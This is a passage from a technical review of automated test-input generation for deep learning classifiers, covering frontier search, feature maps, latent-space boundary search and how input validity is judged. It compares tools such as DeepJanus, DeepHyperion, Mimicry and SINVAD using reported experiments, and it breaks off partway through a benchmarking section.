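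The choice of reference may explain why the differences are so small for digits. A handwritten 5 is already some distance from the font's 5 before the search changes anything. DLFuzz made small pixel changes to the same seeds, and its images ended up about 9.9 from the reference, so the seeds themselves were probably not much closer. If so, most of the 10.6 distance measured for DeepJanus existed before the search began.

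Measuring distance from the reference could also hide a larger effect, because distances in different directions do not simply add up. If a seed is 9.9 from the reference and the search moves it by 3 at right angles to that direction, it ends up √(9.9² + 3²), or about 10.3, away. If the search moves it by 3.8 instead, it ends up about 10.6 away. These distances are close to the two radii that DeepJanus measured, but the second move is 27% longer than the first. The distance from each frontier image to its own seed would have measured more directly how much change a classifier tolerates.

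The difference between the systems was clearer in human judgements than in the radius. Riccio and Tonella showed crowdworkers one frontier input from each system and asked which digit was easier to recognize or which road was easier to drive. Two people judged each comparison. For digits, both chose the weaker classifier's image in 77% of cases and the accurate classifier's in 4%, and they disagreed in 19%. For roads, the figures were 79%, 9% and 12%. This is good evidence that a tester can learn something about a system's quality by looking at its frontier inputs, at least when the gap in quality is large.

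### The comparison with DLFuzz

On digits, DeepJanus had a significantly larger radius than DLFuzz for both classifiers, and Riccio and Tonella conclude that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly. The radius alone doesn't show this, because it is an average distance from one reference point. A hundred nearly identical images far from that point would have a large radius and cover almost none of the frontier. The archive's distance threshold is better evidence of spread, since it limits how similar the archived pairs can be. DLFuzz also considers distance from the seed when it searches, so its images unsurprisingly stay closer to the reference.

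Riccio and Tonella could not compare DeepJanus with DLFuzz on driving. DLFuzz alters one camera image at a time, whereas a car leaves its lane over a sequence of images, each of which depends on how the car steered before. DeepJanus can test this whole loop of images and steering, an advantage that does not depend on the radius results.

They also describe the DeepJanus digits as more realistic because DLFuzz's images look blurred and noisy. The example images in the paper support this, but an image can look less realistic and still be readable. Riccio and Tonella (2022) later had people label digits from both tools in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Pairs of assessors who agreed with each other judged all the images from both tools valid, and DLFuzz's images kept the seed's label slightly more often (99%) than DeepJanus's (93%).

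DeepJanus needs a good model of the input, such as pen strokes or road curves. In the 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella found no effective model for ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they left DeepJanus out of that part of the experiment. Weißl and colleagues also found that DeepJanus slows down on more complex datasets.

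## Feature maps of where a network misbehaves

DeepJanus returns a list of frontier pairs, and testers have to look through it themselves to see what the failing inputs have in common. A feature map groups inputs for them in a grid whose axes are measurable properties, such as how bold a handwritten digit is. Each cell holds the input that the network handled worst out of the inputs the search found with those properties.

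### How illumination search fills a map

Most search algorithms look for a single best solution. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, looks for the best solution of each kind. If the task is to design a fast robot, it returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of height and weight in a grid. They call this "illumination" because it shows how good a solution can get in each part of the grid.

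The user supplies one function that scores a solution and another that measures its features. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random solutions and place each in its cell, keeping only the best one per cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of the solution in it.
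4. Measure the copy's features and score. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

The search can't aim directly at a cell, because nobody knows in advance which alteration will produce which features.

In testing, the best input is the one the system handles worst. Suppose a tester wants a map for a digit classifier, using only images of the digit 5. Boldness is the number of light pixels. An image is thin if it has fewer than 60, medium if it has 60 to 119, and bold if it has 120 or more. Discontinuity is the total length of the gaps in the stroke. An image is unbroken if this is below 5 and broken if it is 5 to 10. The score is DeepJanus's eval function for digits, which is negative when the classifier fails. The table shows how the search handles seven invented images.

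| Image | Light pixels | Gaps | Score | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed | 75 | 0 | 0.90 | medium, unbroken | stored |
| B, seed | 95 | 2 | 0.60 | medium, unbroken | replaces A |
| C, seed | 50 | 1 | 0.70 | thin, unbroken | stored |
| D, copy of C | 48 | 6 | 0.15 | thin, broken | stored |
| E, copy of B | 125 | 1 | 0.40 | bold, unbroken | stored |
| F, copy of D | 45 | 7 | −0.20 | thin, broken | replaces D |
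| G, copy of E | 110 | 2 | 0.75 | medium, unbroken | discarded, since B scores lower |

The search has now filled four of the six cells, and the cell for thin, broken strokes contains a failure. A tester could reasonably suspect that the classifier has trouble with such strokes.

### Choosing and measuring the features

*DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) brought illumination search to neural network testing. The DeepHyperion tool changes digits and roads through the same control points as DeepJanus and scores them in nearly the same way. Its main addition is a procedure for choosing the axes of the feature map.

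Three of the researchers looked at 630 images of digits, named the properties in which the images differed, and rated each image on five-point scales. Four researchers did the same for 440 roads. The researchers then tried several formulas for each property and kept the one that agreed best with the ratings.

| Feature | Measurement | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Digit: discontinuity | distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
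| Digit: boldness | number of pixels above half brightness | 0.67 |
| Digit: rotation | slope of a line fitted to the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Road: directions covered | number of 10-degree sectors the road points towards | 0.66 |
| Road: complexity | number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 0.63 |
| Road: smoothness | radius of the tightest curve | 0.58 |

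They dropped smoothness for digits because no formula captured it and the raters often disagreed about it. They kept rotation, although its formula had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings and so accounts for less than a fifth of their variation. A tester who sees failures at the "left-leaning" end of that axis may therefore picture the wrong digits.

For driving, they added two features of the car's behaviour: how much its steering angle varies and its average distance from the centre of the lane.

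### What the maps of digits and roads showed

The digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.8%, and every seed was a 5. DeepHyperion ran 30 times for each pair of features, for one hour each time. In the resulting maps, failures were common among thin digits that leaned left, thin broken digits, and bold fives in which part of the stroke had closed into a circle. Zohdinasab and colleagues note that these bold fives can be taken for a 6 or a 9, so the classifier may have been right about some of them.

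The driving maps are harder to interpret. The car often left its lane when it drove near the edge and either kept changing its steering angle or was on a road with a very sharp turn. However, the map that used only road properties (the number of turns and the tightest curve) had no region where failure was very likely. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may be more useful for describing what triggers failures.

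This advantage may be partly circular, because the score measures how close the car comes to the edge of its lane, and one of the behavioural features measures its average distance from the centre. A car that stays near the edge would be expected to cross it more often, and knowing this doesn't help an engineer identify risky roads.

In the earlier DeepJanus results, nearly all the frontier roads for the well-trained car had a curve tighter than the design guideline allows. The DeepHyperion road map shows no high-risk region for tight curves. These results are compatible, because a car whose failures are almost all on tight curves can still get round most tight curves.

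DeepHyperion found far more failures than the older tools. On digits, it found an average of 1,163 to 7,292 failing images per run, depending on the features, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. On roads, it averaged 140 to 213 failures in ten hours of testing, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. It also found failures in significantly more cells for every pair of features.

These numbers make DeepHyperion's advantage look larger than it is. DeepHyperion is designed to fill cells, whereas DeepJanus keeps only a small archive. The low totals for DeepJanus suggest that the comparison counted only what was in that archive.

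### Favouring productive inputs

Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, her doctoral thesis, reports a fairer comparison, along with an improved tool called DeepHyperion-CS. The original tool picks the next input to alter at random, even if altering that input has led nowhere many times before. The new one gives each input x a contribution score:

CS(x) = (number of altered copies of x that entered the map) / (number of times the search selected x)

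Inputs that the search has not yet selected have a contribution score of 1. If the search selects an input twice and only one copy enters the map, the input's score is 0.5. In the experiments, the tool favoured inputs with high scores half the time and otherwise picked at random.

DeepHyperion-CS also treats every score below −0.1 as −0.1. Once a cell contains a failure with that score, the search does not replace it with a worse one, so the stored input is not always the worst one found.

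The new tool found failures in more than 200 cells per run for each pair of digit features. For the pair of rotation and discontinuity, it found failures in over 120 more cells than the original tool did. It improved on the original for five of the six feature pairs across digits and roads.

Zohdinasab then counted every input the older tools had generated, including those they had discarded. On digits, both versions of DeepHyperion still reached significantly more failing cells than DeepJanus or DLFuzz. On roads, DeepJanus did about as well as DeepHyperion-CS for two of the three pairs of features. So the advantage of illumination search is well supported for digits but much less clear for driving.

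### Why the edge of a failing region is not a decision boundary

On a feature map, the failing cells often form a patch surrounded by passing cells. The edge of this patch is a boundary only in feature space, although it looks like a decision boundary. Two images in neighbouring cells have similar boldness and discontinuity but may otherwise look completely different.

In the worked example, C is in the thin, unbroken cell and passes, while F is in the thin, broken cell and fails. Image D was also thin and broken, but the network classified it correctly, so the decision boundary runs between D and F, inside one cell, rather than between the two cells. DeepJanus would have kept D and F as a frontier pair, but MAP-Elites discarded D as soon as it found F. Zohdinasab notes that the two members of a DeepJanus pair are likely to fall in the same cell.

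A passing cell means only that the search found no failure there. The search always keeps a failing input over a passing one in each cell, so the failing patch can grow but not shrink as long as the grid stays the same. DeepHyperion-CS was still reaching new cells on digits at the end of its hour, so a longer run would probably have given a larger patch.

Cell size has a similar effect. If a tester merges four cells into one, a single failure makes the whole area count as failing. Zohdinasab recommends more than 25 intervals per feature as a rule of thumb.

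Comparing the maps with the training data gives further evidence that these features do not determine whether a network fails. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in an average of 61 cells per run where the network handled every training image correctly, and in another 101 that contained no training images. On the map of rotation and boldness, it found failures in about 20 cells of each kind.

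The comparison only partly supports the plausible idea that failures lie where training data is missing, because many failures have the same measured features as training images that cause no trouble. The counts also can't show whether failures are more frequent in these gaps, because that depends on how many cells of each kind the search tried.

### How the search affects the share of failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues also draw maps shaded by how often the system failed in each cell. For each cell, they divide the number of failing inputs by the total number of inputs generated, then average over the runs. They highlight a cell if this average is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65.

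The second condition guards against small samples. For a share p based on n inputs, the lower limit of the Wilson interval, the method they use, is

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. Nine failures out of ten give a lower limit of about 0.60, which is too low. Eighteen out of twenty give about 0.70, which is enough.

Zohdinasab and colleagues call the share a "misbehaviour probability" and say that an input in a highlighted cell is very likely to fail. This is true of inputs generated by the same search but may not be true of others. The formula assumes that inputs are drawn independently, but most inputs in a map are altered copies of earlier ones. The search also copies the input that the network handles worst in each cell, so many copies start out close to failure.

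Suppose the network would misread only 5% of the thin, broken fives that people actually write. The search finds F, which fails, and makes 20 slightly altered copies of it. All stay in the same cell, and 18 fail. Counting D and F, 19 of 22 inputs fail, or 86%, with a lower limit of about 67%. The map would highlight the cell even though the network reads 95% of such handwritten digits correctly.

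The number of failures DeepHyperion finds depends on which features are used as the map's axes. With the same time budget, the tool averaged 7,292 failing images when the axes were rotation and boldness but only 1,163 when they were rotation and discontinuity. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the sixfold difference comes from the search.

Some patterns persist when the search changes. DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS produced similar maps for discontinuity and boldness, and nearly the same maps for driving. This is only mild evidence that the patterns come from the network rather than the search, because the two tools seed the search and alter inputs in the same ways. A shaded map is a good guide to where to look for failures, but estimating how often they will occur in use requires inputs drawn from the operational distribution.

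### Empty cells and searching a chosen cell

According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. In the worked example, the medium, broken cell is empty because the search was short. A cell for digits with no light pixels and a gap in the stroke would stay empty because no such digit can exist.

A tool's own limits can also keep a cell empty. To keep digits recognizable, DeepHyperion-CS rejects any that are too far from their seed. An image could therefore exist for a cell but be unreachable from every seed.

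Blank areas of a feature map are not necessarily safe or impossible to reach. DeepHyperion left large parts of its rotation maps empty, particularly for digits leaning strongly to the left. DeepHyperion-CS reached these areas and found many failures there.

Zohdinasab developed DeepAtash to search a particular cell more thoroughly. The tester picks a target cell, and the tool looks for failing inputs in or next to it. To measure an input's distance from the target in cells, it divides how far each feature is outside the target range by the width of that range, rounds up, and adds the results. If the target is the medium, broken cell (60 to 120 light pixels and gaps of 5 to 10), image C is 10 pixels and 4 units of gap short. Each shortfall rounds up to one cell, so C is two cells away.

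DeepAtash can also reward inputs for being close to failure and for differing from those already found. The version that did this best on digits compared images by their codes in the latent space of a generative model. In one-hour runs, it found an average of 41 failing digits in or next to the target, 16 of them inside it.

The most informative results are for the three target cells that had been empty on the earlier maps. DeepAtash filled all three with digits that the network misclassified, averaging 28, 10 and 2 per run. Zohdinasab had picked empty cells next to filled ones, so this doesn't show that more remote cells can be filled. For three other targets, where the network had usually been right, the averages were 28, 7 and 5. A low share of failures in a cell therefore doesn't mean that a tool searching for failures there will have difficulty finding them.

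DeepAtash also works on text. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the features were the counts of positive words, negative words and verbs. The tool changed reviews by swapping in synonyms, adding a second adjective or repeating a sentence.

Zohdinasab used half of the generated inputs to retrain the networks and the other half to test them. On feature combinations that the networks had not handled at all, accuracy rose from 0% to about 99% without making the networks worse elsewhere. The starting accuracy was 0% partly because DeepAtash returns only inputs that fail. Many of the test inputs also probably resembled inputs in the training half closely, so the result shows that retraining fixes these failures and others much like them.

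It is less certain whether maps help people understand failures. Zohdinasab collected 48 questionnaires comparing feature-based explanations with two methods that highlight the pixels or words behind a network's answer. In 28% of cases, the respondents found none of the explanations useful. Defining the features also takes expert work, and her later tool, DeepTheia, uses a neural network to extract them instead.

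### Maps of boundary pairs in ordinary software

SETBVE, the boundary exploration tool by Akbarova and her colleagues, applies the same idea to ordinary functions. The axes of its map are properties such as the length of the output or the number of errors, and each cell keeps the pair of inputs with the highest program derivative. Every stored boundary pair therefore straddles a change in the program's behaviour, unlike the single inputs in a DeepHyperion map.

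One of Akbarova's examples is a function that reports whether a point lies in a region. In one random pair, (10, 15) is inside the region and (10, 1) is outside, 14 away. The search moves the second point to (10, 9), which is still outside but 6 away from the first. If the output distance counts as 1, the derivative rises from 1/14 to 1/6, and the new pair replaces the old one in its cell. A final step looks for more pairs near the best ones to trace the boundary's shape.

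The grid helps reduce the redundancy in the results of AutoBVA, the earlier tool. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* gives the example of a date function with inputs of 28 and 29 February 2021 and the same two days in 2022. Both pairs show the change from a valid date to an invalid one, so finding the second adds little. A grid whose axes ignore the year would keep only one pair.

On the body mass index function, AutoBVA found a handful of pairs between "normal" and "overweight" because it concentrated on the sharpest changes, while SETBVE traced most of that boundary. Across four functions that Akbarova examined closely, SETBVE covered more cells than AutoBVA, but its pairs had lower derivatives on average. Extending the runs from 30 to 600 seconds clearly increased SETBVE's coverage and hardly changed AutoBVA's.

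Like DeepHyperion, SETBVE does well on a measure it was built to maximize. Akbarova excludes fault detection from the scope of her work, so it remains open whether a fuller map leads testers to more bugs. Her later tool, ABEX, uses the same kind of grid but has a language model devise the changes to inputs. The model's strategies for creating new pairs mainly filled empty cells, while those for altering stored pairs mainly raised the derivatives.

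## Boundary search in the latent space of a generative model

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion rely on hand-built models of digits and roads. In a photograph of a hen, moving a few points on the outline would not change the feathers, shadows, background or camera angle. Researchers have not found a short list of adjustable quantities that covers photographs in general, so Weißl and colleagues could run DeepJanus on only three of the five datasets they used to compare test generators.

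A generative model, a neural network that learns from example images to produce new ones, can replace the hand-built model. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector or code, into an image, and the space of all possible codes is its latent space. A test generator can search this space by changing the numbers in a code, and the resulting images will usually resemble the examples.

### SINVAD and the single latent vector

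*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a code and another, the decoder, turns a code back into an image. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and its code has 400 numbers. SINVAD's basic search adds a random amount to one number in the code, decodes the result and keeps the change if the image's score improves. It then moves on to the next number.

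Kang and colleagues tested whether the VAE helps by running the same search on raw pixels and on latent codes, starting from random values each time. Both searches had to reach a set value of a score that measured how unusual an image was for the classifier compared with its training data. They did about equally well by this score, but in the example shown, the pixel search returned something like static, while the latent search returned a recognizable digit.

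SINVAD can use a different score to search for images that the classifier is uncertain about. It can also search for images that resemble one class but that the classifier labels as another, and the success rate shows which classes the network easily confuses. When Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some training labels, this method revealed the problem sooner than the standard test images did.

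### How Mimicry blends two images

Random changes to a single code give a tester little control over what changes in the image or which boundary the search approaches. Mimicry, the generator by Weißl and colleagues, addresses both problems by using a StyleGAN, a generative model whose code has several layers that affect different aspects of the image. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

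The search has four steps:

1. Pick a class, such as "car", draw a random code for it and generate the image. If the classifier does not label the image "car", draw again.
2. Find the classifier's second most likely class for this image, such as "truck", and draw a code for that class.
3. Blend the two codes layer by layer, with a separate weight for each layer.
4. Score the blended images, adjust the weights and repeat.

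For each layer, the blended code is

w′ = κ × w₀ + (1 − κ) × w_g

where w₀ is the layer's code from the original image, w_g is the code from the target image, and κ is the weight. Suppose the original is a blue car and the target is a white truck. If κ is 1 for the layers that control shape and texture and 0 for those that control colour, the result should be a white car. Intermediate weights give intermediate shapes and colours.

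Choosing the second most likely class as the target directs the search towards a boundary that is probably close. A handwritten 7 can plausibly turn into a 1, but Weißl and colleagues doubt that the regions for 7 and 8 touch. The target can change during the search if a boundary with another class turns out to be easier to reach. Mimicry needs the classifier's confidence scores to choose the target, but no access to its internal workings.

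### The confidence-balance objective

The main score compares the confidence in the original class, p₁, with the confidence in the target class, p₂:

balance = |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

With confidences of 0.48 and 0.46, the score is 0.02 / 0.94, or about 0.02. With 0.90 and 0.05, it is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89. The score is zero when the two confidences are equal, so the search has to minimize it. According to the preprint's text, the score is higher when the confidences are more similar, but under its formula the score is lower.

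Weißl and colleagues evaluate the finished images by boundary distance, the straight-line distance between the classifier's confidence scores and an even split of 0.5 each. The table compares the two measures for three invented images in a three-class problem.

| Original, target and third class | Balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
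| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last image has a perfect balance score but a worse boundary distance than the second, because the third class has some of the confidence. Both measures depend only on confidence, and an image with nearly balanced confidences is not necessarily close to the boundary in the input space.

A second objective rewards blending weights that differ from those already tried, to stop the search from getting stuck. It compares only the weights, so two quite different sets of weights could still produce similar images.

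### How close the three tools came

The experiment used five datasets: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and ten animal classes from ImageNet. All the classifiers had the same network design. Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus. Each tool produced ten boundary candidates per class and could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions for each candidate.

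Mimicry had the lowest boundary distances on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight comparisons, all except the one with SINVAD on MNIST. In the abstract of the published article, Weißl and colleagues report that Mimicry got up to 25 times closer to the boundary.

The table also shows the escape ratio, the share of candidates for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two. Such a candidate may be near some boundary, but it doesn't help test the boundary of the class the tester chose. Runtimes are for 15,000 iterations.

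| Dataset | Escape ratio: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Seconds: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 2% | 79 | 3 | 4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0% | 5% | 13% | 77 | 3 | 8 |
| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 28% | 78 | 4 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – | 81 | 5 | – |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | – | 413 | 8 | – |

Mimicry is clearly better at staying on the chosen boundary, although it takes 16 to 53 times as long as SINVAD. The comparison of boundary distances is less fair, because Mimicry's search directly rewards balanced confidences, while DeepJanus scores all pairs that straddle the boundary alike. A pair can therefore be exactly what DeepJanus was designed to find and still have a large boundary distance.

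SINVAD also has a rule that shrinks its changes when it makes no progress and eventually stops the search. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the earliest possible point, so this rule may partly explain its poor results there. Because SINVAD used VAEs while Mimicry used StyleGANs, the experiment doesn't show how much of Mimicry's advantage comes from its search method and how much from a better generative model.

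### What people saw in the images

Weißl and colleagues then showed people ten images per tool from each dataset and asked them to select every class they recognized. About 20 people per dataset gave usable answers. An image counted as valid if the person recognized any of the dataset's classes, which is one of several definitions of validity in use. In the table, "boundary class" means that the person recognized the original or the target class.

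| Dataset | Valid: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Boundary class: Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 63% | 78% |
| FashionMNIST | 94% | 76% | 82% | 70% | 48% | 47% |
| SVHN | 87% | 67% | 79% | 57% | 37% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 59% | – | 56% | 38% | – |
| ImageNet | 71% | 71% | – | 25% | 31% | – |

For MNIST, people saw the original digit in 46% of Mimicry's images and the target digit in 42%. This is roughly what a tester would hope for if the network's decision boundary were close to the intended one. People still saw the original digit in 69% of DeepJanus's images, and saw the target digit in only 9%.

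The ImageNet result is much less encouraging. People considered 71% of Mimicry's images valid, but they recognized either class of the boundary in only 25% (the original in 19% and the target in 6%). In nearly half of the images, they recognized a class other than the two that the search was balancing. People may have confused similar classes in some of these, because the ten classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray. But if the classifier assigns similar scores to "cock" and "hen" for an image in which people see neither, the image is weak evidence of how well it tells cocks from hens.

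Weißl and colleagues suggest that Mimicry's blends of two animals can look like unfamiliar objects. SINVAD mostly blurred the original photograph, and at ImageNet's higher resolution people could often still tell what it showed. SINVAD's higher figure of 31% is therefore not evidence that it makes better boundary images.

With only ten images per tool and dataset, a few odd ones could shift these percentages considerably. The published abstract's claim of an "up to 36% higher validity rate" matches the relative difference between 80% and 59% on CIFAR-10, which is 21 percentage points.

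### Pulling codes towards the average

One way to get more recognizable images is truncation, which moves a code towards the generator's average code, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ × (w − w̄)

If a number in the code is 5 and its average is 2, setting ψ to 0.6 changes it to 3.8. Lower values of ψ usually give more realistic but less varied images.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation during boundary search. They truncated the original latent code, then used bisection to find the smallest amount of blending with another class that changed the classifier's prediction. For each setting, two assessors judged 25 of the resulting images. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 without truncation, 20 with ψ at 0.6 and 17 with ψ at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13, 17 and 16 respectively. Truncation also made the accepted images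 more alike on both datasets.

An adaptive version lowers ψ in steps for each code until the code produces a usable image. On MNIST, this gave 15 valid failures from 161 starting codes, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 gave 20 from 455. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version was hardly better than no truncation.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a search without blending, which lowers ψ until the classifier's prediction changes. They favour blending in their abstract, but in their discussion they call the simpler search the most efficient. The best blending setting found more valid failures per starting code on MNIST (9.3% against 3.8%) and CIFAR-10 (13.5% against 6.0%), but the simpler search found more on FashionMNIST (26.8% against 13.0%).

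### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Their images can look more realistic than a StyleGAN's, but each one takes much more computation to generate. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that Mimicry's search would take about 19 minutes per ImageNet test case with a diffusion model.

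On ImageNet, their tool, HyNeA, used an average of 17 to 25 classifier evaluations per test case, depending on the classifier, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, and took somewhat less time. HyNeA attaches a second network, called a hypernetwork, that adjusts the diffusion model's intermediate results, and trains it afresh for every test case. The training uses gradients, which show how to change the hypernetwork's weights to move the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, so HyNeA needs access to the classifier's internals.

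People judged that the original class was still present in 79% of HyNeA's images and 29% of Mimicry's. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, HyNeA's images averaged 0.75 and Mimicry's averaged 0.39. These ratings came from only 20 people. The study also replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, which reward confidence in the wrong class and similarity to the original image. The results are good evidence that HyNeA finds realistic failures, but they don't show which tool is better at finding balanced boundary inputs.

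### Changing one feature at a time

Even a realistic boundary image may not show which visible change affected the classifier's decision. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that changes individual numbers, or channels, inside a StyleGAN. The generator has 9,088 channels, many of which each control a single visible feature, such as glasses or eyebrows.

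DETECT first estimates which channels have the most influence on the classifier, then changes each one separately. A vision-language model classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the classifier is supposed to detect glasses, adding glasses should change its output, and DETECT adjusts that channel until the image is close to the boundary. Raising the eyebrows should make no difference, so if it greatly lowers the classifier's confidence, DETECT reports a spurious feature, meaning one that the classifier relies on but shouldn't.

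Chen and colleagues compared a simplified version, which skips the relevance check, with Mimicry. The simplified version was faster and changed the images less on all four tasks. For glasses, it took 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 97 for Mimicry. It came closer to the decision boundary for glasses and gender, Mimicry came closer for car detection, and the difference for dog breeds was not significant. Changing one feature seems to work best when the boundary depends on a small, local detail.

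The search for spurious features produced a more useful finding for testers. Two classifiers that detect glasses were both more than 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but 65% of the features that influenced the first were relevant to the task, compared with only 41% for the second. The second classifier responded more to features such as lighting and face width.

### What the search inherits from the generator

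A search in latent space can only return images that the generative model can produce. Kang and colleagues point out that a VAE learns from a small sample of plausible images and may represent the rest poorly. Weißl and colleagues trained three of their StyleGANs on the same images as the classifiers they were testing. If a shared training set contains no hens in snow, the classifier has not been trained on any and the generator is unlikely to produce them, so the search will probably miss the inputs that the classifier is least prepared to handle. Truncation makes this worse by keeping the search near the average.

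Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by starting with generators trained on larger and more varied datasets. Their results still depend on how well the generator separates features, because a channel that adds glasses may also change the eyebrows or nearby shading.

Mimicry needs a generator that can produce an example of the target class on request. Weissl and colleagues tested it on facial attributes such as smiling with a generator that could not do this, and Mimicry changed the classifier's answer in only 1% of cases.

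Blurring can mislead a tester in a different way. If SINVAD's VAE blurs a photograph until the classifier becomes uncertain, the search has measured how much blur the classifier tolerates, which may have little to do with the difference between the two classes.

The control points in DeepJanus show a tester what the search varies, but the dimensions of a latent code are unlabeled. If a search of the latent space never returns a hen in snow, the tester cannot tell from the results whether the classifier handles such images well or the generator cannot make them.

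## Whether boundary inputs are valid and keep their labels

Most test generators assume that a changed image is still an input the network should handle and still has the label of its seed. If either assumption is false, a reported failure may not be a real error by the network. Boundary search makes both assumptions less reliable, because it pushes an image towards the point where its label might change.

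### Validity, realism and label preservation

Ordinary programs can often check their own inputs. For example, a square root function can raise an exception for a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any image of the right size, so an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal.

In their 2022 study of test generators, Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for an animal classifier. A digitally altered image of a dog may look nothing like a real photograph and still be valid, because people can tell that it shows a dog.

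Label preservation is separate from validity. If DeepJanus changes a 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid but no longer has its seed's label.

### Two automatic validators

DAIV and SelfOracle check validity automatically. Both train a VAE, the kind of generative model SINVAD uses, on the same images as the network under test, then use it to encode and reconstruct each generated image. The VAE usually reconstructs images much less accurately when they differ from its training images, so both tools treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is invalid.

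They set the threshold for "large" differently. DAIV needs a second dataset of images from outside the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two datasets. Its score also accounts for how uncertain the VAE is about each pixel.

SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester chooses the share ε of normal images that the tool may wrongly reject. The threshold t is then the value for which

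P(error > t) = ε

Riccio and Tonella set ε to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one in 10,000 images that resemble the training set.

Neither tool checks whether an input keeps its label. If an image of a 5 is changed until it clearly shows a 6, both tools would probably accept it, because it resembles the training images.

### What people saw in images from five generators

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and ImageNet photographs. The five were DLFuzz, SINVAD and DeepJanus, along with DeepXplore, which changes pixels, and Feature Perturbations, which uses a generative model. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset, all meant to show a 5. For ImageNet, each generator except DeepJanus produced 20 images meant to show a pizza.

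They recruited 220 crowdworkers and had two assess each image. Each worker either picked a class or said that the image did not belong to the task. The table leaves out images on which the two workers disagreed. The label percentages are shares of the valid images.

| Generator | Valid: MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet | Label kept: MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 77% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 94% |
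| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 90% | 60% | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 100% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 61% | – | 93% | 9% | – |

SINVAD's results on SVHN show that a valid image may not keep its label. People recognized a digit in 90% of its images, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. The network may therefore have labelled many of the "failures" correctly.

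The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but their counts imply that a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way across generators and datasets.

On MNIST and ImageNet, both validators accepted all 25 images that people judged invalid. On MNIST, DAIV also rejected 138 images that people could read, and SelfOracle rejected 60. Many of these had slight background noise, which hardly bothers a person, but the training images all have completely black backgrounds. On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned so many textures and shapes that they could reconstruct almost anything, including incoherent patchworks.

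On SVHN, most of the images that the validators correctly rejected came from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white digits look unlike photographs of house numbers. Both validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's images, including 46 that people could read. The validators seem to detect whether an image resembles the training data, which is a poor measure of whether people can recognize it.

### The same search with three generative models

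The study could not isolate the effect of the generative model because its five generators used different search methods. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used one search method with three kinds of model: a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN, the family that includes StyleGAN) and a diffusion model. The search started from 100 codes per model and task, discarded those whose image the classifier already got wrong, and altered the rest until the classifier's answer changed. Then 364 people judged the images, again with two people per image.

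The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. Each entry shows how many images the classifier got wrong, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept their label.

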